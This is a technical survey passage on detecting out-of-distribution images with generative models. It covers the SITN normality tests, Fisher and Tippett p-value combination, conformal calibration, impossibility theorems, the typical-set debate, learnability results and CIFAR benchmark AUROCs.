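A VAE's encoder and decoder both contain information about whether an image is unfamiliar, but the two contributions can cancel in the likelihood. *Rethinking Test-time Likelihood* (2024) therefore keeps the intermediate results that lead to it, which it calls the likelihood path. With $z$ for a code of image $x$, these are

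$$T(x,z) = \big(\mu_x(z),\ \sigma_x(z),\ \mu_z(x),\ \sigma_z(x)\big)$$

The first two are the decoder's predicted mean and standard deviation for the image, and the others are the encoder's for the code. The choice follows from the theory of sufficient statistics, which are summaries that keep all the information in the data about a distribution's parameters. A Gaussian's mean and variance describe it fully. *Rethinking Test-time Likelihood* argues that DoSE's hand-picked statistics have no such justification.

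Sufficiency here, though, concerns only the distributions inside the VAE, which may be similar for familiar and unfamiliar images. The decoder's mean also has as many values as the image, so unless a further step compresses it, estimating its density would be as hard as estimating the image's.

### Signal in the Noise

Removing the minus signs from a Gaussian sample leaves its length unchanged, but the result is obviously not a Gaussian sample, because about half of its 3,072 values should be negative. A test of how the values are distributed would catch this. Bomatter and colleagues apply such tests to the codes of a flow-matching model. If the model is accurate, the code of an in-distribution image is a draw from a standard Gaussian with independent coordinates, so its 3,072 values are independent draws from a one-dimensional standard normal. A single image therefore has the statistical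 advantage that typicality tests get from batches.

Their method, Signal in the Noise (SITN), has five steps:

1. Train a flow-matching model on familiar images.
2. Run its differential equation backwards from the test image to obtain a code $z$ with $D$ coordinates.
3. Measure how far the coordinates' distribution is from a standard normal one.
4. Measure whether the coordinates depend on each other.
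5. Convert both measurements into quantiles among held-out familiar images, and use the larger quantile as the score.

Step 3 uses the Anderson-Darling statistic. Let $u_i$ be the probability that a standard normal draw falls below the $i$-th smallest coordinate. The statistic is

$$S_{\mathrm{AD}} = -\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} (2i-1)\,\ln\big[u_i\,(1-u_{D+1-i})\big] - D$$

It increases if the coordinates have the wrong mean, variance or shape.

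Step 4 uses a Fourier transform to find how much power the code has at each frequency, and divides the standard deviation of these powers by their mean:

$$S_{\mathrm{CV}} = \frac{\sigma_{\mathrm{PSD}}}{\mu_{\mathrm{PSD}}}$$

Independent Gaussian noise spreads its power evenly across frequencies, apart from random variation, which gives an $S_{\mathrm{CV}}$ of about 1. Repeating patterns concentrate the power at fewer frequencies and raise $S_{\mathrm{CV}}$. The input from Wang and colleagues that repeats one pair of numbers has the best possible typicality score, but its $S_{\mathrm{CV}}$ would be at least 39 because all its power lies at two frequencies.

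SITN doesn't compute the likelihood, so it doesn't need the term for how much space expands or contracts along the path, and the two statistics add almost no computation. The table compares its AUROCs with those of earlier methods on the same flow-matching models.

| Familiar / OOD data | Plain likelihood | Typicality | DoSE | PNG-corrected | WAIC | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.802 | 0.782 | 0.332 | 0.946 |
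| CIFAR-10 / CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.432 | 0.615 | 0.450 | 0.671 |
| SVHN / CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.984 | 0.729 | 0.745 | 0.986 |
| SVHN / CelebA | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.736 | 0.996 |
| CelebA / CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.717 | 0.224 | 0.609 | 0.910 |
| CelebA / SVHN | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.776 | 0.077 | 0.449 | 0.986 |

SITN is best or within 0.003 of the best on every pair. Typicality and DoSE do worse than guessing on CIFAR-10 against CelebA, because the CelebA likelihoods cluster more tightly around the CIFAR-10 average than the CIFAR-10 likelihoods do. Morningstar and colleagues measured 0.976 for DoSE on this pair with Glow. Part of the difference may come from how each group shrank the CelebA images, since Bergamin and colleagues found that the interpolation method alone changes results on this pair considerably.

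Bomatter and colleagues also damaged CIFAR-10 test images in 19 ways and measured how well the CIFAR-10 model detected each kind of damage.

| Damage | Plain likelihood | Typicality | DoSE | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Contrast | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Defocus blur | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Elastic distortion | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
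| Fog | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Frost | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Glass blur | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Impulse noise | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| JPEG compression | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Motion blur | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| Pixelation | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Saturation | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
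| Shot noise | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Snow | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| Spatter | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| Speckle noise | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Zoom blur | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Average | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.85 |

SITN beat DoSE on 11 kinds of damage and lost on seven, including three of the four kinds of noise. Its largest gains were on JPEG compression and pixelation. Of the two statistics, the Anderson-Darling statistic responded more to brightness, and the power spectrum more to motion blur and pixelation.

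### Simple images remain suspicious

Typicality and DoSE scores, like the likelihood, depend on how simple an image is. Among CIFAR-10 test images, Bomatter and colleagues found that both scores, unlike SITN's, were strongly related to PNG file size, though not linearly. This dependence affects which images each method ranks as most suspicious. A random sample of 150 images from the pooled CIFAR-10 and SVHN test sets would include about 108 house numbers, but the 150 images with the lowest likelihoods included none. Typicality's top 150 were mostly CIFAR-10 photographs with plain backgrounds, and DoSE's were also mostly photographs, whereas most of SITN's were house numbers.

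SITN has a related weakness. Large patches of constant color remain visible in the codes, so the Anderson-Darling statistic flags them even in CIFAR-10 photographs. Bomatter and colleagues suspect that the network's architecture causes this. SITN assumes that the flow turns familiar images into Gaussian noise, but real flows do this only roughly. In *WAIC, but Why?*, Glow's codes for familiar and unfamiliar images lay at average distances of 42 to 54 from the center, while the expected distance for Gaussian noise is 55.4. A threshold taken from the theoretical normal distribution could therefore raise many false alarms, so SITN compares each statistic with its values on held-out images.

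### Rules for combining statistics

The methods so far combine their statistics in different ways. DoSE and the layer-wise gradients add up log-densities, SITN takes the largest quantile, and the LID method uses two thresholds. Bergamin and colleagues use p-values. A statistic's p-value is the share of held-out familiar inputs with a value at least as extreme, so 0.01 means that only one familiar input in a hundred looks as suspicious. Fisher's method, from 1925, combines $k$ of them into

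$$X^2 = -2\sum_{j=1}^{k} \ln p_j$$

For familiar inputs and independent statistics, this follows a chi-squared distribution with $2k$ degrees of freedom. Taking the largest quantile is equivalent to taking the smallest p-value, which is known as Tippett's method.

Fisher's method suits inputs that are slightly unusual on several statistics, while Tippett's suits inputs that are very unusual on one. Suppose image A has p-values of 0.04 and 0.04 on two independent statistics, and image B has 0.004 and 0.8. Fisher's method gives a combined p-value of $p_1p_2(1-\ln p_1p_2)$, which is 0.012 for A and 0.022 for B. Tippett's method gives $1-(1-p_{\min})^2$, which is 0.078 for A and 0.008 for B. At a false-alarm rate of 2 percent, Fisher's method flags only A and Tippett's flags only B.

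If the second statistic is a copy of the first, image A's second p-value adds no evidence. Its combined p-value should therefore be 0.04, but Fisher's formula still gives 0.012. A detector that uses Fisher's formula with a 2 percent target for false alarms would flag every familiar image with an individual p-value below 0.054, so its actual false alarm rate would be 5.4 percent. Tippett's formula is too cautious, with an actual rate of about 1 percent.

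Bergamin and colleagues found a correlation of only −0.014 between typicality and their score statistic for a PixelCNN++ trained on Fashion-MNIST, so the independence assumption in Fisher's method was reasonable there. The table gives some of their AUROCs. The last column gives the results of applying DoSE's kernel estimates to the same two statistics.

| Model, familiar / OOD data | Typicality | Score statistic | Fisher's method | Sum of log-densities |
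|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN++, Fashion-MNIST / MNIST | 0.831 | 0.882 | 0.937 | 0.882 |
| Glow, Fashion-MNIST / MNIST | 0.481 | 0.911 | 0.860 | 0.890 |
| PixelCNN++, CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.650 | 0.707 | 0.730 | 0.724 |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.865 | 0.794 | 0.868 | 0.851 |
| Hierarchical VAE, CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.868 | 0.734 | 0.860 | 0.818 |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | 0.551 | 0.580 | 0.584 | 0.584 |

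Fisher's method usually does slightly better than the sum, but either can do worse than the better statistic alone when the other statistic fails. The differences are no larger than those between training runs. For two saved versions of one Glow model with the same test log-likelihood, the score statistic had AUROCs of 0.794 and 0.689 on SVHN.

The sum of log-densities also treats unusually low values of a statistic as suspicious. This wastes information if only high values indicate unfamiliar inputs, as with both statistics here. SITN's statistics also have a known direction, and replacing its largest quantile with kernel estimates lowered the AUROC from 0.946 to 0.915 on SVHN and from 0.671 to 0.615 on CelebA. But for a DoSE statistic such as the likelihood, both high and low values can be suspicious, so the other rules would have to be changed before they could be used with it. Dauncey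 and colleagues found that the sum worked slightly better than Fisher's method for their layer-wise gradients. They suggest that it handles the strong correlation between neighboring layers better.

### What held-out data can fix

As with DoSE, a threshold taken from the combined scores of held-out familiar inputs avoids these errors. Araz and Spannowsky (2026), in *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches*, do this with a method called conformal prediction. If $m$ of the $n$ held-out familiar inputs score at least as high as a new input, the new input's p-value is

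$$\hat p = \frac{m+1}{n+1}$$

If the new input is also familiar, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the $n+1$ scores, so the chance that $\hat p$ is at most 0.01 is at most 1 percent. This holds for any score, any number of held-out inputs and any dependence between the underlying statistics. The bound applies to the average over possible held-out sets, so the rate for one particular set can be somewhat higher.

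For SITN, Bomatter and colleagues split the held-out images in two. They use one half to convert the two statistics into quantiles and the other to estimate the distribution of the larger quantile. They also prove an upper bound on the false-alarm rate of a particular calibrated detector. With their 5,000 validation images and a target of 1 percent, the bound is about 16 percent at 95 percent confidence. This is very loose, and the measured rates on CIFAR-10 test images were close to the target. Tippett's formula was nearly as accurate for SITN's two statistics but much too conservative for two statistics that both measured normality.

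All of this requires the held-out inputs to come from the same source as the familiar inputs the detector is later used on. In a simulated particle search, Araz and Spannowsky calibrated a classifier on collisions outside a mass window and applied it to collisions inside. Its features were correlated with the mass, so ordinary background inside the window got p-values that were too low. These p-values implied a signal of about 46 standard deviations, far above the five at which physicists usually claim a discovery. Reweighting the calibration data removed the false signal.

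A detector with a perfectly calibrated false-alarm rate can still miss most unfamiliar inputs. For example, a detector that ignores the input and flags one in a hundred at random has a false-alarm rate of exactly 1 percent, but it misses 99 percent of unfamiliar inputs. Bergamin and colleagues had a milder version of this problem with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which sets the threshold so that, on average, familiar inputs make up no more than a chosen share of the flagged ones. The procedure worked well with a PixelCNN++ or similar model trained on Fashion-MNIST. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and any target share below 20 percent, it flagged only five images, all of them familiar.

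Calculating a rate of missed detections requires an assumption about the unfamiliar data. Bomatter and colleagues calculate the rate for data whose codes are Gaussian with the wrong variance. Multiplying all coordinates by the same number doesn't change SITN's power-spectrum statistic, so the detection rate for such data depends almost entirely on the Anderson-Darling statistic.

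## What no score can guarantee

For every score, there are unfamiliar sources that it detects no better than chance, even if the score uses the true density of the familiar data instead of a model's estimate. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) prove this in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*.

### Different inputs with the same score

Suppose a familiar source produces four images, A, B, C and D, equally often, and a detector gives A and B a score of 3 and C and D a score of 5. Another source produces only A and C, each half the time. Half of its scores are also 3 and half are 5, so every threshold flags the same share of images from both sources.

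The general proof works the same way. Let $P$ be the familiar distribution, with density $p$, and $\varphi(x)$ any score. To build a different distribution $Q$, draw a score $t$ exactly as often as $P$ would produce it, then draw an input with that score, but in different proportions than under $P$. For each $t$, choose a part $A_t$ of the inputs with that score and make it rarer by a factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

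$$q(x \mid \varphi(x)=t) = \frac{1}{C_t}\,p(x \mid \varphi(x)=t) \times \begin{cases}\lambda & \text{if } x \in A_t\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The constant $C_t$ makes the probabilities sum to one. $Q$ differs from $P$, but the scores have the same distribution under both. The detection rate therefore equals the false-alarm rate at every threshold, and the AUROC is exactly 0.5. The proof requires only that a non-negligible fraction of familiar inputs have the same score as other familiar inputs.

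Zhang and colleagues illustrate the result with points in a plane whose two coordinates are independent standard Gaussians. The log-density of a point depends only on its distance from the center. They construct two other sources that keep this distance but change the point's direction:

- The folded cloud flips the sign of the second coordinate whenever the two coordinates have opposite signs. All points then lie in two opposite quadrants.
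- The diagonal source moves each point to $(z, z)$ with $z^2 = (x_1^2 + x_2^2)/2$, so all points lie on a line.

Both changes would be obvious in a plot of the points. But the log-densities under the original Gaussian have the same distribution for all three sources, so Bishop's rule has an AUROC of 0.5 on both altered sources. The typicality test does no better, because it computes its score from the log-density.

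A detector that flagged points on the diagonal would do better, catching the whole diagonal source with practically no false alarms. For the folded cloud, even the best possible detector of single points has an AUROC of only 0.75, because half of the familiar points lie in the same two quadrants. Testing points in batches would help, because on average only one in 1,024 batches of ten familiar points falls entirely in those quadrants. But averaging log-densities over a batch would not reveal the fold at any batch size.

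Using several statistics makes the blind spot smaller but does not remove it. The same proof works if $\varphi(x)$ is a list of numbers, as long as different inputs share the whole list. Some inputs must share a list, because a 32 by 32 pixel color image takes 24,576 bits of raw storage, while ten 64-bit statistics take only 640.

One of Bomatter and colleagues' two SITN statistics ignores the order of the values in an image's code, and the other depends only on the code's power at each frequency. Neither changes if a Gaussian code is shifted until its largest value comes first, with values that fall off one end moved to the other. An ordinary Gaussian code of 3,072 values has its largest value first only once in 3,072 draws on average, so a detector that checked this position would identify the shifted codes almost perfectly. Adding that check would catch these codes, but other gaps would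 remain.

*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) extends the theorem by showing that several different sources can share the same score distribution. When they do, a single score is not enough to distinguish them, so we cannot always use it to identify the kind of unfamiliar data.

The theorem's sources are constructed to defeat a particular score, so it does not show that any natural data set is undetectable. But similar failures do occur with natural data. For example, the typicality test missed NotMNIST letters because they had likelihoods like those of in-distribution data.

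### The price of a ratio's power

A likelihood ratio is the best test against its own background distribution, but it loses power against other unfamiliar data. If the familiar data follow the same Gaussian in the plane as before, and the background is that Gaussian moved to center (2, 0), the log-ratio depends only on the first coordinate. The table gives exact AUROCs for unfamiliar Gaussians with three different centers.

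| Center of the unfamiliar data | Plain likelihood | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), as in the background | 0.816 | 0.921 |
| (−2, 0) | 0.816 | 0.079 |
| (0, 5) | 0.999 | 0.500 |

The likelihood ratio does better than the plain likelihood on the data it was designed for. But it ranks data on the opposite side as more familiar than in-distribution data, and it completely misses a shift in the second coordinate that the plain likelihood detects almost perfectly.

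Zhang and colleagues conclude that comparing ratios, or any other scores, is useful only after researchers have agreed on which unfamiliar distributions matter.

### Whether the model or the rule is at fault

The theorem does not explain why likelihoods fail on house numbers in particular. In 2026, Bomatter and colleagues still described competing explanations, including the typical set, errors in the trained model, and the dominance of low-level features.

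On the typical-set view, house numbers may have a high density under the true CIFAR-10 distribution but occupy so little volume that they almost never appear. Zhang and colleagues instead attribute the failure to the model. They assume that SVHN lies outside the support of CIFAR-10, the set of images that the CIFAR-10 source can produce, because nobody would expect to draw a house number from this source, even with infinitely many draws. If they are right, the true density of every house number is zero, and Bishop's rule would work perfectly with a perfect model. Changing coordinates would not affect this, because a point outside the support stays outside under any invertible map.

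#### How small the error can be

A model can be almost perfect and still rank every unfamiliar input above every familiar one. Zhang and colleagues imagine a million familiar items, all equally likely, and ten thousand unfamiliar items that the familiar source never produces. A model moves 1 percent of the probability from the familiar items to the unfamiliar ones:

- Each familiar item keeps 99 percent of its probability, or $0.99 \times 10^{-6}$.
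- Each unfamiliar item receives $0.01 / 10{,}000 = 10^{-6}$, which is slightly more.

Bishop's rule now has an AUROC of 0, although the average negative log-likelihood of familiar items rises only from 13.8155 to 13.8255 nats. If there were only a hundred unfamiliar items, moving a little over 0.01 percent of the probability to them would produce the same AUROC.

The error in real models may be far smaller. In the 2018 experiments, a Glow model trained on SVHN needed about 6,319 bits per house-number image, which suggests there are at most roughly $2^{6319}$ typical house-number images. The CIFAR-10 model needed about 7,339 bits for such an image, so it gave each a probability of roughly $2^{-7339}$. By this estimate, all typical house-number images together receive about $2^{-1020}$ of the CIFAR-10 model's probability. Nobody would ever see one among its samples, and removing this probability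 would not measurably change the likelihood of photographs.

Ordinary training does little to remove such errors. The penalty is infinite if a model gives zero probability to something the familiar source can produce, but close to zero if it spreads a little probability elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues argue that maximum-likelihood training on limited data therefore favors distributions that are too spread out.

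They also show that the architecture is not the obstacle. They trained PixelCNN++ models to raise the likelihood of Fashion-MNIST clothes and lower that of MNIST digits, much as Kirichenko and colleagues had done with flows. The AUROC rose from 0.097 to 1.000, while the average log-likelihood of held-out clothes fell only from −1,550 to −1,562. So there are models that fit clothes nearly as well and reject digits, but ordinary training doesn't produce them. The experiment used the digits that the detector was supposed to catch, so it doesn't provide a general way to find such models.

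#### Arguments against the typical set

Zhang and colleagues prove that if familiar and unfamiliar data overlap, even a detector that knows both distributions must sometimes be wrong. They also prove that, with such overlap, a wrong model can detect unfamiliar data better than the right one. For instance, if a model's density is proportional to $p/q$, applying Bishop's rule to it gives the optimal ratio test.

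They demonstrated the second effect by treating a Glow model pretrained on CIFAR-10 as the true source. A smaller Glow, trained briefly on 40,000 of its samples, fitted new samples worse than the original did, at 3.67 bits per dimension compared with 3.45. But the smaller model detected CelebA faces better, with an AUROC of 0.98 compared with 0.96 for the exact density.

Zhang and colleagues find these consequences implausible for pairs of datasets such as CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and take this as evidence that the two don't overlap. The argument is weak, because overlap can be too small to matter. Two Gaussians with variance 1 and means 20 apart overlap everywhere, yet if we draw one sample from each, the best detector ranks only about one in $10^{45}$ such pairs of samples wrongly.

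Their argument about the typical set itself is better. Suppose a sequence has 100 independent digits, each of which is 1 with probability 0.75 and 0 otherwise. Nearly all samples contain about 75 ones, so the typical set consists of such sequences and excludes the sequence of 100 ones. Proponents consider it safe to flag anything outside the set because the set is small and contains nearly all the probability. But replacing one sequence that has 75 ones with the all-ones sequence gives a set of the same size with more probability, since the all-ones sequence is $3^{25}$, or about 850 billion, times as likely as the one removed.

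The typical set's small size and high probability therefore cannot justify using it to detect anomalies. If anything, these criteria favor Bishop's rule, because the smallest set with a given probability consists of the most probable sequences. What distinguishes the typical set is that its members are all about equally likely, and Zhang and colleagues see no reason why that should matter for detection. It could matter if anomalies were expected to have unusually high likelihoods, but that is an assumption about the unfamiliar data.

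The success of typicality tests doesn't settle the dispute. If a model mistakenly gives house numbers likelihoods far above those of photographs, a test for unusual likelihoods will flag them whatever their true density. DoSE benefits from the same error. Zhang and colleagues therefore interpret both methods as corrections for a known model error.

#### The reply from noise

Le Lan and Dinh doubt that the distributions of different natural image data sets have separate supports. Adding any amount of Gaussian noise to either of two data sets makes its density positive for every possible image, so the supports overlap. They also note that geometric intuition fails even for high-dimensional Gaussians, so it is an unreliable guide to whether two data sets are separate.

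The noise argument shows that exact separation is fragile, but a positive density can still be extremely low. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of one brightness level, and the closest photograph the source could produce differs from a given house number by 50 levels in every value. The noise then makes the log-density at the house number about $3072 \times 50^2/2$, or 3.8 million nats, lower than at the photograph. Bishop's rule would easily flag the house number. The typical-set account requires the true density there to be high, and noise alone does not make it high.

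Le Lan and Dinh also construct a case in which a perfect density conflicts with visual judgment. In a picture of 15,625 pixels, nearly all are close to black, about one in a thousand is white, and one in ten thousand is a particular dark gray. The near-black pixels are spread over a thousand times as much color space as the white ones, so black and white have the same density, about $10^{-3}$, while the dark gray has a density of $10^{-4}$. Bishop's rule and a typicality test on single pixels both flag the dark gray and accept the white, although most viewers would pick out the white pixels.

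The dark gray pixels are the rarest, so the density is statistically correct in this example. The example shows that a person's idea of an anomaly can depend on something other than density, but it does not show that house numbers have a high density under the CIFAR-10 distribution.

#### What is proved and what is assumed

Theorems show that every score has blind spots, that perfect detection is impossible when the distributions overlap, and that positive densities depend on the choice of coordinates. They do not show whether CIFAR-10 and SVHN overlap. Zhang and colleagues call their own assumption of separate supports untestable. Finding no house numbers among CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images rules out, with 95 percent confidence, only a house-number probability above about 0.006 percent, and the typical-set account requires a probability of only a small fraction of that.

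Both sides agree that the trained model gives images of house numbers high densities but almost no total probability, and they disagree about whether a perfect model would do the same. If the estimation-error account is right, better density models could eventually make Bishop's rule work, but their likelihood on held-out familiar data, the usual measure of model quality, would barely increase.

### Better density models can be worse detectors

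Li and colleagues argue that common detectors measure the wrong thing. A density model measures how likely the familiar source is to produce an input, but the user wants to know whether the input came from somewhere else. In their simplest example, the familiar data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the unfamiliar data have mean 2 and the same variance. The model is a Gaussian with variance 1 and an adjustable mean $\mu$.

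With the best-fitting mean, $\mu = 0$, Bishop's rule has an AUROC of 0.855. The AUROC is highest, at 0.921, in the limit as $\mu$ goes to minus infinity, where the fit becomes infinitely bad. It already rounds to 0.921 at $\mu = -2$. The wrong mean helps because the rule then flags only high values, but choosing that direction requires knowing where the unfamiliar data lie.

They found the same conflict with real images. For the features of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, they started from the Gaussian model behind the Mahalanobis distance and gradually replaced its covariance matrix with the identity matrix. The fit to familiar features steadily worsened, while detection of ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from other classes, steadily improved. With RealNVP flows of various sizes trained on CelebA faces, the AUROC for detecting CIFAR-10 was low for the worst-fitting models, rose as the fit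 improved, and then fell as it improved further. The conflict does not always occur, since Ding and colleagues had found that better-fitting diffusion models on DINOv2 features were also better detectors.

Even a strong image generator can fail to detect out-of-distribution inputs. Li and colleagues scored images by the training loss of a Diffusion Transformer, a large diffusion model trained on ImageNet. This score detected iNaturalist photographs reasonably well but failed badly on close-up pictures of textures. When they added noise to the texture images, the model often reconstructed them accurately, although it had never trained on them.

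The criticism also applies to typicality, because a test must first choose the property in which an input should be typical. In the standard Gaussian with 3,072 values, the center is atypical in distance, but the average of its values is typical because samples also average close to 0. A point whose values are all 1 is at a typical distance from the center, but its average is about 55 standard deviations too high. The formal definition of the typical set uses the density as this property, and the density again depends on the coordinates.

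The user's purpose also affects which differences count. Li and colleagues imagine a training set with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common, each dog breed is a hundred times rarer than each cat breed, so a model of breeds makes every dog look more suspicious than every cat. That difference is irrelevant to someone who wants to detect other animals. A model of the two species would suit them better, but to choose it they must first decide what should count as unfamiliar.

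Features from a classifier have the same problem, because training keeps whatever separates the familiar classes. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost completely with the cats', and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 0.537.

A detector can fail even when its features contain the relevant difference, because the directions that reveal it may not be known in advance. For four ImageNet classifiers, restricting the Mahalanobis distance to the most useful directions raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But finding those directions required the unfamiliar images, and the best directions for one unfamiliar set worsened detection of others, so the trade-off in the impossibility theorem also appears in real data.

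Li and colleagues recommend methods that try to estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. The obvious approach is to train a classifier with an extra class for everything else, but the training examples for that class have to resemble the out-of-distribution inputs it later receives. They trained a network with keyboards and porcupines as the familiar classes and cups and skyscrapers for the extra class. The network correctly rejected bottles and cans but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are more like the familiar classes.

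### When detection can be learned

Since no detector works against every unfamiliar source, learning theorists ask which restrictions on the sources make detection possible. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, start from a collection of possible pairs $D$, each consisting of a familiar and an unfamiliar source. An algorithm $A$ receives a set $S$ of $n$ familiar examples and chooses a detector from a set $\mathcal{H}$. Detection is learnable if, for every pair in the collection,

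$$\mathbb{E}_S\left[R_D(A(S)) - \inf_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R_D(h)\right] \le \epsilon(n)$$

where $R_D$ is the expected error on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and $\epsilon(n)$ shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. In other words, with enough familiar examples, the algorithm must come close to the best available detector, whichever pair it faces.

If the collection contains every possible pair, this is impossible for any non-trivial set of detectors. One cause is overlap between the familiar and unfamiliar sources. In the extreme case, both sources always produce the same image, and a share $\alpha$ of the inputs is unfamiliar. The best rule is to label the image familiar if $\alpha$ is below one half and unfamiliar otherwise. An algorithm trained only on familiar examples has no information about $\alpha$, so either answer is wrong for some mixtures, and more familiar examples will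 not help. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves similar impossibility results for the AUROC, which does not depend on $\alpha$.

Separate supports do not guarantee that detection is learnable either. Fang and colleagues show that with fully connected neural networks, detection is learnable for all pairs of distributions with separate supports only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are $256^{3072}$ possible color images of 32 by 32 pixels. An algorithm that accepted only the images it had already seen could need a training set of comparable size.

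Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthen the negative result and add positive ones. They consider a weaker kind of learnability, called non-uniform, in which the algorithm always finishes but nobody can bound in advance how many examples it will need. Separate supports do not guarantee even this weaker learnability. Any finite training set is consistent with infinitely many pairs of sources, so an algorithm must either reject nearly everything it hasn't seen, including most familiar inputs, or risk accepting unfamiliar ones. If half of the inputs are unfamiliar, no algorithm can keep its expected error below 25 percent for every pair.

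The table shows which further assumptions help.

| Assumption besides separate supports | Learnable without a bound on sample size | Learnable with a bound |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A known minimum distance between the supports | Yes | If the familiar support has a known maximum width |
| Density of either source cannot change too abruptly | Yes | If the familiar support has a known maximum width |
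| Familiar support is convex | No, in two or more dimensions | No |
| Familiar support is convex and the familiar data have a density | Yes | No |

If the minimum distance is known, the algorithm accepts any input within that distance of a training example. If the familiar density is smooth, the algorithm estimates it and accepts the regions where it is high enough, which is essentially Bishop's rule. That rule therefore has a guarantee when the supports are separate, as Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath assume, provided there is enough data and a known limit on how abruptly the density changes.

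"Enough data" is a hard condition to meet for images, however. Halving a 3,072-dimensional cube along every dimension produces $2^{3072}$ smaller cubes, and no training set could cover more than a tiny share of them. Convexity is also implausible for photographs, since it would mean that the pixel-by-pixel average of a cat photo and a truck photo is a possible familiar image. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks have favorable properties that worst-case theorems do not assume.

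Fang and colleagues also do not expect any algorithm to work in every case. They consider far-OOD detection, where inputs differ clearly from in-distribution data in content and style, learnable under suitable conditions. They leave open whether near-OOD detection, where the two distributions may overlap, is feasible.

Unlabeled inputs that arrive during use contain some information about the unfamiliar source, but they may be ambiguous. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) considers a detector that adjusts its threshold as the familiar data drift. If high scores become more common, the familiar data may have changed, or outliers may have appeared. The unlabeled scores can be identical in both cases, so no rule based on them can distinguish the two.

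Suppose the detector must keep its false-alarm rate at $\alpha$ through any such drift, and a share $\pi$ of the arriving inputs are outliers. In the worst case, the largest share of an ideally informed detector's detection rate that it can guarantee is

$$\kappa = \frac{\alpha}{\pi + \alpha(1-\pi)}$$

With $\alpha$ at 5 percent, this is 84 percent when 1 in 100 inputs is an outlier and 51 percent when 1 in 20 is, so the guarantee weakens as outliers become more common.

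## How far the benchmark results carry

Most published scores for these detectors come from a few pairs of image collections, especially CIFAR-10 against SVHN. SVHN's house numbers differ so much in contrast and complexity from CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles that a detector can separate them without a good model of either. Flagging images with small PNG files requires no trained model, yet by Serrà and colleagues' figures it would score 0.923 on this pair, higher than many of the methods in earlier sections.

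### Photographs of other objects

A detector has no such shortcut with CIFAR-100, whose photographs come from the same parent collection as CIFAR-10's and are the same size, but show 100 other kinds of object. The table gives AUROCs for both OOD sets, with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data.

| Score | Model | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain likelihood | Glow | 0.064 | 0.520 |
| WAIC | five Glow models | 0.143 | 0.532 |
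| Typicality | Glow | 0.870 | 0.548 |
| DoSE, kernel estimates | Glow | 0.973 | 0.569 |
| Ratio to Tiny Images model | Glow | 0.939 | 0.668 |
| Complexity correction | Glow | 0.950 | 0.736 |
| Complexity correction | diffusion | 0.921 | 0.519 |
| Filling in masked parts | diffusion | 0.992 | 0.604 |
| DiffPath | diffusion, trained on ImageNet | 0.856 | 0.580 |

Morningstar and colleagues measured the first four rows, Schirrmeister and colleagues the fifth, and Serrà and colleagues the sixth. Heng, Thiery and Soh (2024) measured the last three in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model*.

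A detector with an AUROC of 0.57 is of little practical use. If the scores of both groups follow normal curves of equal width, it catches about 8 percent of the unfamiliar photographs at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. At the same false-alarm rate, a detector with an AUROC of 0.668 catches about 15 percent, and one with an AUROC of 0.973 catches 86 percent.

The highest AUROC in the CIFAR-100 column, 0.736, is too optimistic because that evaluation used training images as the in-distribution data. Even new CIFAR-10 photographs scored 0.618 against those images. If the scores again follow normal distributions, removing this advantage would lower the CIFAR-100 AUROC to about 0.63. With a diffusion model, the same correction does no better than guessing on CIFAR-100.

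Results with other models are mostly similar. Bergamin and colleagues tried typicality, gradients and combinations of the two on PixelCNN++, Glow and a hierarchical VAE, and no AUROC on CIFAR-100 exceeded 0.60. Testing two images at a time raised the best result to only 0.63. In the comparison by Heng and colleagues, an energy-based model, which is a density model without a normalizing constant, scored much higher, at 0.830. Two other energy-based models scored 0.500 and 0.620, so this type of model is not a reliable solution.

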